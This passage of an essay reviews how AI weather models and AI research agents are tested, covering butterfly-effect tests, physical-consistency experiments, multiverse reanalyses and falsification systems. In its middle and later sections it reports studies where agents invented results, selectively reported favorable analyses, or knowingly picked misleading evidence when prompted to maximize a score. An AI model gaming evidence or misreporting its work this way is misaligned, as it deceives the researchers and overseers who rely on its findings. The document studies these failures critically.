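Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather, because its developers had released four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously without retraining it. Forecasts with 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. Forecasts with 1-hour steps were useful for only 2.0 days, but smaller errors grew faster, starting at small scales and then spreading to larger ones. This pattern of error growth is much closer to ICON's.

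Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. At the smallest scales, its runs eventually differed by more than is physically possible. The network could also become unstable near the poles, so they excluded latitudes above 60 degrees when measuring the divergence of the winds. In an example from the tropical Pacific, the differences between runs didn't consistently grow fastest early on where it was raining, whereas in physics-based simulations they do.

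The useful range is also shorter for the simpler reason that every step adds some error. The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to make a 2-day forecast, while the 24-hour network takes nine to make a 9-day forecast. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the shorter-step networks only to fill in the hours between longer steps, because those networks were less accurate.

The Lorenz results don't fully match Pangu-Weather's behavior. Shortening the time steps made little difference to Lorenz networks given only the slow variables, but it made errors grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's training data, ERA5, includes some smaller-scale weather, which may explain the difference. The Lorenz experiment is still the better evidence that missing detail removes the butterfly effect, because the researchers controlled exactly what was missing.

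### Right at one scale and wrong at another

The newer probabilistic models produce many forecasts from one starting state, so their designers have to get the spread among forecasts right. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and a version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for smaller processes. The study compared 50 forecasts from each model, again starting from 26 June 2021, with forecasts from a European physics-based system.

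In all four models, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth at small scales, but their results show this clearly only for NeuralGCM. At about 400 kilometers, its forecasts began much closer together than the physics-based ones and didn't reach the same spread. The other three models began with about as much spread as the physics-based system, whose spread was already at its maximum at that scale. This left no room for further growth, so the comparison couldn't show whether those models would have produced it.

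They also measured how much energy the wind gained or lost at each scale. In the physics-based system, small-scale motion lost energy over four and a half days while the largest scales gained it. All four AI models matched this closely at scales above roughly 800 kilometers. Below that, only NeuralGCM lost energy roughly as expected, while GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy and FourCastNet 3's energy stayed about level.

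NeuralGCM did worse on the amount of energy at those small scales. It had too little, while the other three models had realistic amounts. It also filters out the smallest motions to keep its calculations stable. Chen and colleagues measured the energy at each scale but not where it went, so some of NeuralGCM's apparent transfer to larger scales could be energy that the filter removed.

### Correcting one variable to see whether the others follow

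Another test concerns physics at the scale of whole weather systems. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so temperature affects the height at which a given pressure occurs. Differences in that height push air sideways, and away from the equator, Earth's rotation deflects the moving air so that it blows roughly along lines of equal height. If a model has learned these connections, correcting its temperatures should improve its heights and then its winds.

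Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tried this with four AI models in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They let each model run for 30 days, long enough for its forecast to diverge from the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures with the true ones every six hours and corrected nothing else. The table shows how much the errors in other variables at the 500-hectopascal level fell compared with an uncorrected run. A minus sign means the errors grew.

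| Model | Height, at four latitudes | East–west wind at 2°N | East–west wind at 60°N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% | 33% |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% | At least 44% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% | 26% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −9% | 15% |

Three of the four models carried the correction over from temperature to height. Only Aurora and Prithvi WxC also substantially improved the wind near the equator. Aurora was one of the six models that failed Selz and Craig's butterfly test, so a model can respond sensibly to a large-scale correction and still lack the fast growth of small errors.

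GraphCast's result depended on both the region and the variable. When Diggikar and colleagues corrected the winds instead, its temperature errors fell by 69% at 40°N but rose by 41% at 2°N. GraphCast connects wind and temperature well outside the tropics, so it is not physically inconsistent in general.

The correction method may also have caused some of the failures. Replacing one variable outright can create a combination of temperature, wind and pressure that never appeared in training. When GraphCast's temperatures were corrected at all 37 levels of the atmosphere, the winds near the South Pole reached almost 1,900 meters per second. Leaving the top 11 levels uncorrected, as in the table's results, prevented this. Each result comes from a single run starting on 1 February 2023, so small differences between models mean little.

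The good results near the equator are harder to interpret, because the effect of Earth's rotation almost vanishes there and the usual link between temperature and wind is weak. In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues found that temperature could still determine tropical winds in a physics-based model, but that the winds improved appreciably only when temperature errors were below about 0.25°C. Diggikar and colleagues say that the AI results confirm this idea. But the experiment was testing whether the AI models follow real physics, so their behavior is weak evidence about the atmosphere.

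In another of their experiments, adding realistic errors of 0.7 to 2°C to the temperatures reduced Prithvi WxC's improvement in tropical wind only from about 31% to 27%. Charney's model would have needed much more accurate temperatures. Prithvi WxC may therefore rely on a statistical association between temperature and wind that differs from the connection in the physics-based model.

### When a physics-based model gets the lowest physics score

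Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, compared forecasts of 820 heat waves, cold spells, heavy rains and tropical cyclones. From each forecast they calculated ten physical quantities that apply to every type of event and five specific to its type, such as the winds' transport of moisture for heavy rain or the warmth of the core for a cyclone. They then compared these with the same quantities in ERA5. If E is the error in a quantity and S is a fixed scale for it, the score is

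100 × exp(−(E/S)²).

A perfect match scores 100, and an error as large as S scores about 37.

Six AI models averaged between 35.5 and 46.0 on the ten shared quantities, while the US Global Forecast System, which solves physical equations, averaged 26.8. This doesn't mean the AI models obey the laws of physics better, because the benchmark measures how closely a forecast's structure resembles ERA5. The AI models started from ERA5, while the US system started from its own estimate of the weather. The US system scored 30.3 when compared with its own later estimates instead. A model can also follow the equations but put a storm in the wrong place, which lowers its score for heat, cold and rain. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem for cyclones by measuring each storm around its own center.

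The models' overall ranking by physics score was close to their ranking by ordinary forecast error, with a correlation of 0.89. But for the cyclone Meari, the physics scores of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by 9.5 points, even though their errors were within 10% of each other on all 15 measurements of wind, temperature, humidity and height. Across all the cyclones, Aurora best matched the winds circling the center and GraphCast best matched the warm core. Neither result shows whether a model captures a storm's peak winds, because ERA5 is too coarse to resolve them fully.

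### Matching the test to the question

The claim that a model "has learned atmospheric physics" is too vague to test. A hurricane's position in three days depends mainly on the large-scale winds that steer it, so the relevant evidence for a track forecast is the model's record on recent storms, along with tests of whether it connects temperature, pressure and wind over long distances. Failing the butterfly test, which checks whether very small initial errors grow as fast as they should, is a poor reason to ignore such a forecast. Errors in current measurements of the starting conditions are already too large for that missing growth to matter much.

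The failure matters more to an agency deciding whether to pay for better weather satellites. Diggikar and colleagues hope that AI models can help with such decisions because these models run much faster than physics-based ones. An AI model might reasonably estimate the benefit of satellites that would halve today's starting errors, because its forecasts diverge at a realistic rate when errors are that size. But Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps would greatly overstate how much further ahead the agency could forecast if starting errors fell to a thousandth of today's.

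## Varying the analysis of the same data

An AI agent that analyzes a survey or a set of patient records usually has one fixed dataset. It must decide which records to leave out, how to measure each quantity and which statistical method to use, and other reasonable decisions might have led to a different conclusion. Researchers can test for this by reanalyzing the same data with those other decisions.

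### Twenty-nine teams and one question about referees

Human analysts often disagree when they work from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, including how many red cards each referee had given each player over the player's career.

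The organizers converted each team's result into an odds ratio, where a number above 1 means dark-skinned players have higher odds of a red card. The median was 1.31. If players with the lightest skin got a red card in one match out of 200, players with the darkest skin would get a red card in about one match out of 153.

Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. By convention, an effect is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, but all except the two highest were between 0.89 and 1.71. The full range exaggerates the disagreement because the highest estimate was almost uninformative, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and the second highest was also very uncertain.

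The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, which are factors that an analysis holds fixed so that they can't account for the result. A single control can change the result. Suppose, for example, that referees give a player a red card in 1% of matches in a strict league and 0.5% in a lenient one, whatever his skin tone. If dark-skinned players play 60% of their matches in the strict league and light-skinned players play 30%, dark-skinned players will get a red card in 0.80% of matches and light-skinned players in 0.65%. An analysis that doesn't control for league will show dark-skinned players getting 23% more red cards per match, while one that does will show no difference.

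Both analyses are correct, but one examines who gets more red cards and the other examines whether referees treat players in the same league differently. The question given to the 29 teams could mean either, so part of their disagreement probably came from estimating different things.

Teams in the project disagreed about whether to control for league. One team's leader noticed that controlling for league and club might explain why some teams found no significant effect. But the records gave each player's league and club only at the time of data collection, while the red cards came from his whole career. The organizers let the teams that had used these controls decide whether to drop them.

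Organizers of such projects may choose questions because analysts have no settled method for them, so a random sample of studies gives a better estimate of how often results depend on the analyst. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a project in which at least five researchers reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 randomly chosen published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance, but most of the reanalyses still supported the original study's main claim, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Same Data, Different Results*. Experiments were more robust than observational studies. One likely reason is that random assignment makes the groups similar from the start, so the choice of controls matters less.

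### Running every reasonable analysis

The referee project took 20 months. *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the project team recommends a multiverse analysis or a specification curve for researchers who can't recruit many analysts. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, run every combination and report the whole spread of results. The number of combinations grows quickly. Seven decisions with three options each give 3⁷, or 2,187, analyses.

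A specification curve plots the estimate from each analysis as a dot, ordered from lowest to highest. A grid below the dots shows which options each analysis used. Readers can see how many estimates fall on either side of zero, and whether the analyses that used a particular option cluster at one end.

Someone still has to list the options, and that person may omit choices that an analyst with other habits or opinions would make. Hundreds of AI agents can instead each analyze the data from scratch, without a preset list.

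### AI analysts told what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this to test claims written by AI agents. The agents worked on three questions, each with its own dataset:

- Do referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players? (the data from the 29-team project)
- Do AI tools make programmers slower? (a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems)
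- Do people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely? (American election surveys)

Each agent had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a method, write and run code, and report whether the data supported the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues specified the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they had read the question differently. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

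The researchers also varied the prompt. In the neutral version, they asked for a rigorous analysis. In the skeptical version, they added that the hypothesis was probably false, and in the enthusiastic version, that it was probably true. In the result-seeking version, they described the task as a stress test and told the agent to search exhaustively for the technically defensible analysis that most favored the hypothesis. In the strongest version, they added in capital letters that the agent had to maximize the evidence by any means, and told it not to mention this in its report.

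In pilot runs, some agents invented results, and others recalled the published referee findings instead of analyzing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI agent audit the full record of every run, including the code and its output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the share that failed, for all four models together and for the models with the lowest and highest overall failure rates.

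| Prompt | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Enthusiastic | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Result-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongly result-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have raised that model's score, since AI judges tend to favor models similar to themselves. The auditor still failed almost half of that model's runs with the strongest prompt. But across all models, 43% of runs passed the audit when agents were told to get the result by any means.

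Agents with the strongest prompt judged the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news, 66 for programming, and an amount in between for the referee question. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Even among runs that passed, estimates of the effect of television news ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of controls and whether the agent pooled different election years.

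Most of this gap came from telling agents to search for a result. The skeptical and enthusiastic prompts, which expressed an opinion without asking for a search, led to only modestly different verdicts. A scientist who tells an agent that a hypothesis seems plausible therefore takes a much smaller risk than one who keeps asking it for stronger evidence.

Bertran and colleagues also used agents to test a human analysis. They gave agents the written method of one of the 29 referee teams and let them decide anything it didn't specify. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details missing from the write-up had not determined that team's result. But the agents started from the team's main choices, so the exercise didn't test those.

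### When stating a belief is enough

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) also tested claims written by AI agents but found a larger effect of opinion. Their agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating an opposing one. All received the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously, and none was told to look for a particular result.

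On all four questions, the two groups of agents reported results that leaned toward their assigned beliefs. For the immigration question, 42 human teams with known views had already analyzed the same surveys. They estimated how much support for welfare would change when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the estimates of teams for and against immigration differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, which Miao and colleagues calculate as 72% of the human gap.

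Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, saw the results of each round before planning the next, and finally chose one of the 100 to report. The agents' records show that the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged in later rounds, and that the final choice widened the gap further. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt treated it as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration prompt attributed it to differences between countries and planned to control for them.

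Opinion mattered more in the study by Miao and colleagues than in the one by Bertran and colleagues, possibly because Miao and colleagues' agents had to produce 100 results and pick one, while the earlier agents could stop at the first analysis that seemed reasonable. The agents' freedom to choose what to estimate was not the main cause, since similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues specified the quantity in advance.

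They also ran the experiment with the immigration figures shuffled among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. This is a removing variation, so the difference between the two groups should have disappeared if it came from a real effect. It shrank to 0.8 points but remained clearly detectable. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so an accidental pattern in it can't explain why they disagreed.

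Anyone can check an agent's claim by shuffling the values of the supposed cause and asking the agent to repeat the analysis. If the agent still reports an effect, it is not a reliable guide to whether the original effect was real. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, likewise proposes using reasonable changes to test whether an agent can tell signal from noise.

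An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). In a sample of 40, a majority of three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 (78%), although individual reviewers often disagreed. The reviewers read a summary with about as much detail as a published paper gives. They did not see the other 99 analyses the agent tried, so they couldn't have detected selective reporting. A summary may also be inaccurate. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which describes a tool for mapping the choices in large collections of agents' analyses, reports measurable gaps between the agents' code and their written accounts.

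### How unusual a reported result is

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built a multiverse from every analysis the agents had run, including discarded ones and those from 20 added agents with no assigned opinion. Of more than 6,000 analyses, they kept the 4,392 that passed the AI review. In the resulting specification curve, 71% of the estimates are negative and the rest are positive.

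How an agent measured immigration affected the result most, though no single choice fully determined its direction. Using the number of immigrants living in a country made a negative result much more likely, while using the number arriving made a positive one more likely. Agents with the pro-immigration prompt had about twice the odds of choosing arrivals as those with the anti-immigration prompt.

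Miao and colleagues then proposed a number, the m-value, for how far a reported result lies from the middle of such a collection. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection,

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t).

A p-value, the usual measure of significance, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the reported one if researchers repeated the same analysis on new data and there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis instead. For example, one human analysis found a negative effect of immigration with a z-score of −12.2, meaning the effect was 12.2 times as large as its standard error, an estimate of its uncertainty. A result is usually significant when its z-score is beyond about ±2. The analysis had an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or roughly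 66 of them, had a z-score of −12.2 or lower.

Of the 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical draws from the agents' collection. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting by the teams. When they rebuilt the collection with a different agent and model, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, 93% of the human results kept the same classification as extreme or not extreme.

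Selective reporting is only one possible explanation. The researchers removed agents' analyses that failed the review but kept every human analysis that had a usable z-score. A flawed human analysis could therefore look extreme because agents' analyses with the same flaw had been removed. For instance, someone who treats thousands of survey answers from one country as independent will underestimate the uncertainty and get a very large z-score. Also, about 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that no agent used.

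An extreme result isn't necessarily wrong, either. In the made-up league example, if 99 analysts ignored the league and one controlled for it, the m-value would flag the only analysis that had correctly found no bias.

### Changing one choice at a time in cancer research

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to test papers written by humans. They chose 20 studies based on a large American cancer registry, ten highly cited and ten more recent. They divided the findings into 2,190 claims, such as the average age at diagnosis for patients with a certain tumor, and had an agent try to reproduce each one from the data.

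The agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 77.4% of the claims. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Liu and colleagues attribute 251 of the 420 failures to data problems, mostly missing data, and 48 to the agent's mistakes. Another main cause was incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. The grading relied on the agent's report of what it had done, not on an inspection of its code.

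Only findings whose every claim had been reproduced went on to the robustness test. There were 579 of them, out of 901. The main procedure has four steps:

1. **Select the choices.** A language model lists the analytical choices behind a paper's findings, such as which patients to include or which statistical model to use. It ranks them by importance and feasibility and keeps at most 20, before anyone has seen an alternative result.
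2. **Propose alternatives.** For each choice, a model proposes one defensible alternative, or two if they differ substantially. Another model reviews whether each is scientifically justified.
3. **Run both versions.** A coding agent first runs the original analysis unchanged and checks that it still gives the expected result. It then changes the one choice, along with any calculations that depend on it, and saves both outputs and the exact difference in the code.
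4. **Assess the consequences.** A model decides whether the new result changes the finding, merely qualifies it or leaves it standing, or whether the comparison was inconclusive or impossible. If the finding changes, a model scores the effect on the paper's conclusions from 1 to 9. Scores of 7 to 9 mean that a main conclusion needs a major qualification, loses its support or reverses.

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure with four models. They also gave two coding agents the papers, data and earlier results and asked them to find and test important choices in their own way. Together, the models and agents flagged 55 of the 579 findings (9.5%) as fragile.

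A coauthor with medical expertise then examined ten high-scoring cases and found that in nine, the agent hadn't produced a defensible alternative analysis that changed the conclusion in an important way. In seven of these, the alternative only slightly qualified the paper's conclusion. One paper, for example, had treated a nonsignificant result as a sign that a rare breast cancer doesn't raise the risk of other cancers. The agent correctly pointed out that the data still allowed for a raised risk, but the paper already included caveats about this. In the other two cases, the alternative analysis was probably worse than the original.

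The unresolved case concerns melanomas inside the nose, mouth and throat. The paper attributed their rising number mainly to tumors in the nose. The agent directly compared the trend in the nose with the trend elsewhere and found no significant difference (p = 0.46). But the data are noisy and the statistical model may not fit them well, so the expert recommended consulting a statistician. A nonsignificant difference also doesn't show that the two trends are equal.

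### The bone cancer case

One of the two cases with a weaker alternative received the highest possible score, 9. The original paper found that deaths from bone sarcoma, a cancer that starts in bone, were not significantly less common among patients diagnosed in the 2000s and 2010s than among those diagnosed in the 1990s, after adjusting for differences between patients. The original analysis included patients in the registry's category "Bones and Joints", while the agent selected every tumor whose location code was in the range for bones and joints. This added 3,974 records, and survival now appeared to have improved significantly in both decades.

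The expert noted that the added records changed which disease the analysis was about. A location code shows where a tumor was found, not its type, so using it to select records can bring in other cancers located in bone.

This could create an apparent improvement. Suppose 40% of sarcoma patients die of their cancer in both periods, while deaths from the other cancers fall from 50% to 30%. If the other cancers make up a third of the records, overall deaths fall from about 43% to 37%, even though sarcoma is as deadly as before. The extra records also reduce uncertainty, so a small change is more likely to be statistically significant.

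The code ran correctly, and the agent had changed only one choice. A reviewer had to know what the registry's categories mean to see that the new analysis was worse. The model that reviewed the proposed alternatives should have caught the problem but didn't.

### Why the two pictures differ

Liu and colleagues contrast their results with those of the two earlier studies and conclude that the medical papers were highly robust to the alternatives they tested. But the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about whether medicine is more reliable than social science.

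Agents in the earlier studies could build a completely different analysis, while the main procedure in the cancer study changed one choice and kept the rest. Testing changes one at a time can miss a reversal that they produce together. Suppose an estimated effect is 1.0, and each of four reasonable changes lowers it by 0.3. Any one of them leaves an effect of 0.7, but all four together give −0.2. The immigration results were somewhat similar, because their direction depended on combinations of choices.

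The questions also differed. Many of the cancer findings are descriptive, such as an average age or the number of cases per 100,000 people, and the registry defines most of the categories. An analyst has less freedom in defining a patient's age than in defining a concept like "support for the welfare state". Liu and colleagues also tested only findings that an agent could fully reproduce, which probably excluded many that depended on unstated choices.

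Bertran and colleagues got their 66-point gap partly by ordering agents to find a result, while Liu and colleagues told their agents to propose defensible alternatives. When Liu and colleagues gave agents only a neutral description of each paper's topic and asked for a fresh analysis, none of the 39 comparable reports contradicted the paper's central conclusions. These agents could choose their whole analysis, so this result is better evidence that the central conclusions are robust than the tests of single choices are.

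The figure of 9.5% is not a reliable estimate of how many findings are fragile. The expert checked ten flagged cases and most were false alarms, but ten is too few to dismiss the rest. If a quarter of the flagged cases were truly consequential, a random sample of ten would still include none about 6% of the time. Nobody checked the findings that weren't flagged. Of the 55 findings, 41 were each flagged by only one of the six analysts, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that different analysts find different problems. It could equally mean that many of the flags were noise.

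### What reanalysis can't remove

A claim can survive every analysis of one dataset and still be false, because the data themselves may be biased. Suppose the drifting sensor from the earlier catalyst example reads 1% lower each day while the reactor's output stays constant. After 30 days it would read 26% too low. An agent could average the readings by day or by week, drop unusual values, and fit a straight line or a curve, but every analysis would show a steady decline. The false claim that the catalyst is losing its activity would have a tiny p-value and an unremarkable m-value.

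Varying the analysis of the same data mainly tests whether a claim depends on the analyst, rather than whether it describes the real mechanism. This test is still useful for AI agents, because an agent can try 100 analyses in about 15 minutes and report only one. A result that disappears when other agents make equally reasonable choices is not a sound basis for an explanation. Even a result that survives may be wrong, because the agents may share the same mistaken habits or the data may be misleading.

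The referee study has the same limit. Silberzahn and colleagues stated that their data could show how strongly skin tone and red cards are related, but not whether one causes the other. The records listed the cards but not the fouls that led to them, so even if all 29 teams had found the effect, they could not have told biased decisions apart from differences in how players behaved. A better test would show referees videos of identical fouls in which only the player's skin tone differs, so that the player's conduct could not explain any difference in red cards.

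## Choosing the variations and interpreting passes and failures

A false claim of referee bias would probably fail the test with videos of identical fouls, but it might pass a dozen new analyses of the red-card records. The meaning of a pass or failure therefore depends on which variations someone chose and whether that person wanted the claim to pass.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 40 of 100 claims by AI agents are right about the mechanism, and a robustness test passes 90% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 36 right claims and 18 wrong ones pass, so two thirds of the claims that pass are right. Only 4 of the 46 claims that fail are right.

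The choice of variations affects how many wrong claims get through. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Variations | Wrong claims that pass | Total passes | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 of 60 | 84 | 43% |
| As above | 18 of 60 | 54 | 67% |
| Demanding | 6 of 60 | 42 | 86% |

With the easy variations, 84 of the 100 claims pass, but a claim that passes is hardly more likely to be right than an untested one.

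The share of claims that were right to begin with also matters. If only 10 in 100 are right, the original test passes 9 right claims and 27 wrong ones, so three quarters of the passes are wrong. This could easily happen if agents produce many claims with little effort.

### Agents that choose their own evidence

Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, tested what happens when an AI agent can choose the evidence for its own claim. They simulated systems with known equations, such as the equation for a substance that drifts and spreads. A fixed program then checked whether a list of candidate terms contained everything needed to write the equation. The program could confirm that it did and list the terms needed, report that something was missing, or give no verdict.

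The program received only one of twelve numerical summaries of the full simulation. The summaries differed in how many moments in time they sampled and how many wave-like weighting functions they applied to the data. Seven moments sample the faster waves poorly, so the sums come out wrong, and the program then attributes the mismatch to a missing term.

Each summary also had a score, with 10 points for any definite verdict. A confident verdict that something was missing could add up to 4 more points, while a successful identification could add at most 1. In one example, a coarse summary that led to a false report of missing physics scored 13.77, higher than the 10.87 for a finer summary that led to the correct equation.

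The table compares three ways of choosing the summary. The first set has 1,800 cases, and in 1,500 of them the list was complete. The second has 900 cases based on a public benchmark.

| How the summary was chosen | First set: wrong | First set: no verdict | Second set: wrong | Second set: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1,500 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Four summaries had to agree | 3 | 362 | 0 | 255 |
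| Finest summary every time | 41 | 317 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by score gave the wrong verdict in every case where the list was complete. In the second set, most of the errors were of the opposite kind, with the program accepting 69 equations that lacked a diffusion term. The 1,500 errors were partly due to a badly designed score. Adjusting its constants afterwards cut the errors to 13 in 180 at best, but someone who designs a bad score for real research may not find out that it is bad.

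Three Claude models also chose among the summaries after the program had evaluated them. When told to be accurate, they picked summaries with wrong verdicts in 2 to 7 of 180 cases with complete lists. That rose to 102 to 174 cases when they were told to maximize the score, and to 179 or 180 when they were told to report missing physics. Ignorance doesn't explain these choices, because in separate prompts Claude Opus 4.8 named the coarsest summary as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. It still chose that summary in 175 of those 188 when asked to report missing physics.

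Requiring four summaries to agree removed nearly all the errors but often left no verdict. Always using the finest summary did better on the second set, where it was right every time. Researchers could therefore stop an agent from picking convenient evidence by choosing the best available test beforehand, if they know which one that is.

### Trying again until the claim passes

An agent can also pass a robustness test by revising its work and trying again. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a system for studying how AI models work, has a verification agent that tests whether conclusions hold when the methods, datasets or models change. If a conclusion isn't robust, another agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. The cycle continues until the result is reliable and robust or the system has used up its budget for revisions.

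Scientists revise failed hypotheses too, and a revision may correct the mistake. But suppose each wrong claim in the earlier example gets five attempts, and each revision is still wrong and has an independent 30% chance of passing. Then 83% of the wrong claims eventually pass (1 − 0.7⁵). Nearly all the right claims pass too, so only about 44% of the claims that pass are right. Someone who sees only the final version can't tell that the test has lost most of its value. A final test that the system had never used would restore that value.

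There is evidence that research agents select results this way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry a project from an idea to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both had access to test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favored experiments with high test scores even when training or validation results were weak. However, neither system trained on the test data or favored benchmarks on which its own method did well.

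*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar case from an evaluation called InnovationEval. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once that selection was removed. Data from a different period can reveal the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used data from a later year to measure how much coding agents' gains had been overstated in the year used for tuning.

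These flaws are hard to catch by reading only the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it classified papers correctly 51% of the time from the text alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

These studies concern agents that select results, either on their own or when instructed to. None of the studies trained a model with robustness checks as the reward. Such training could teach a model to write claims that pass the checks whether or not they are right.

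### Asking an agent to attack the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose using agents mainly to look for ways a claim could fail. They contrast science with software, where an agent can run each program it writes and discard those that don't work. An agent that only analyzes existing data has no such check, so more analysis tends to add plausible explanations without ruling any out. New experiments can rule them out, and until someone runs them, Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's conclusions in empirical science as hypotheses.

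In a demonstration of how easily agents can support opposite conclusions, two agents received data from the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no such link. The table gives both results as the change in depression score, on a 27-point scale, for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter of blood.

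| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link that the first one found. The instructions also caused much of the difference. The first agent had instructions to use the survey's weights and adjust for factors such as income and smoking, while the second had instructions to ignore the survey's design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The experiment shows that someone can get a desired conclusion by prescribing the analysis, but it is weaker evidence of what agents would choose by themselves.

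Fa and Culjak's proposal doesn't depend on this example. They argue that scientists often skipped trying to refute claims because it took time, and that agents have removed this excuse. They propose that every claim come with the best attempt to refute it, and that journals require a runnable analysis that reviewers' agents can try to break.

One suggestion is to have the agent that produced an analysis also serve as its critic. This takes few extra resources, but the critic may share the mistake it is supposed to find. A separate critic can have the opposite bias and report problems that don't exist, for example if it is rewarded for every failure it finds. In Oikonomou and Raonic's experiment, the instruction to report missing physics produced false reports almost every time, and an expert who checked ten of the flagged cancer findings judged most of them to be false alarms.

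### Why a true claim can fail

Even an unbiased critic will find failures in some true claims if it runs enough tests. Suppose a true claim faces 20 independent variations and noise gives it a 5% chance of failing each one. The chance that it passes all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it fails at least one about 64% of the time. Under these assumptions, rejecting every claim that fails once would discard most true claims.

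A tester could instead repeat each failed variation with new data. The chance that noise causes both failures of a given variation is 0.05², or 0.25%, so a true claim would fail at least one of the 20 variations twice only about 5% of the time. Counting failures needs no new data, and a true claim would fail four or more of the 20 variations less than 2% of the time. But counting can miss a single decisive failure. If a pendulum kept swinging in orbit, the claim that gravity drives it would be false, even if it had passed every test that changed the pendulum's weight.

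The arithmetic also assumes that noise is independent across variations. Twenty reanalyses of one dataset share the same sampling error, so they tend to fail together. Several such failures are weaker evidence against a claim than the same number from separate experiments.

### Combining tests with a limit on errors

The opposite mistake is to run many tests and stop as soon as one supports the claim. With 20 independent tests of a relationship that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is again 64%. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed a system called POPPER to prevent this. It uses AI agents to test claims that people or other models have proposed. It works in rounds:

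1. A design agent proposes something measurable that should be true if there is no relationship, such as a gene being equally active in two types of cell. It sees the names of the available tables and columns but not the data in them.
2. A language model rates whether this prediction really follows from the absence of a relationship, and the system discards tests with low ratings.
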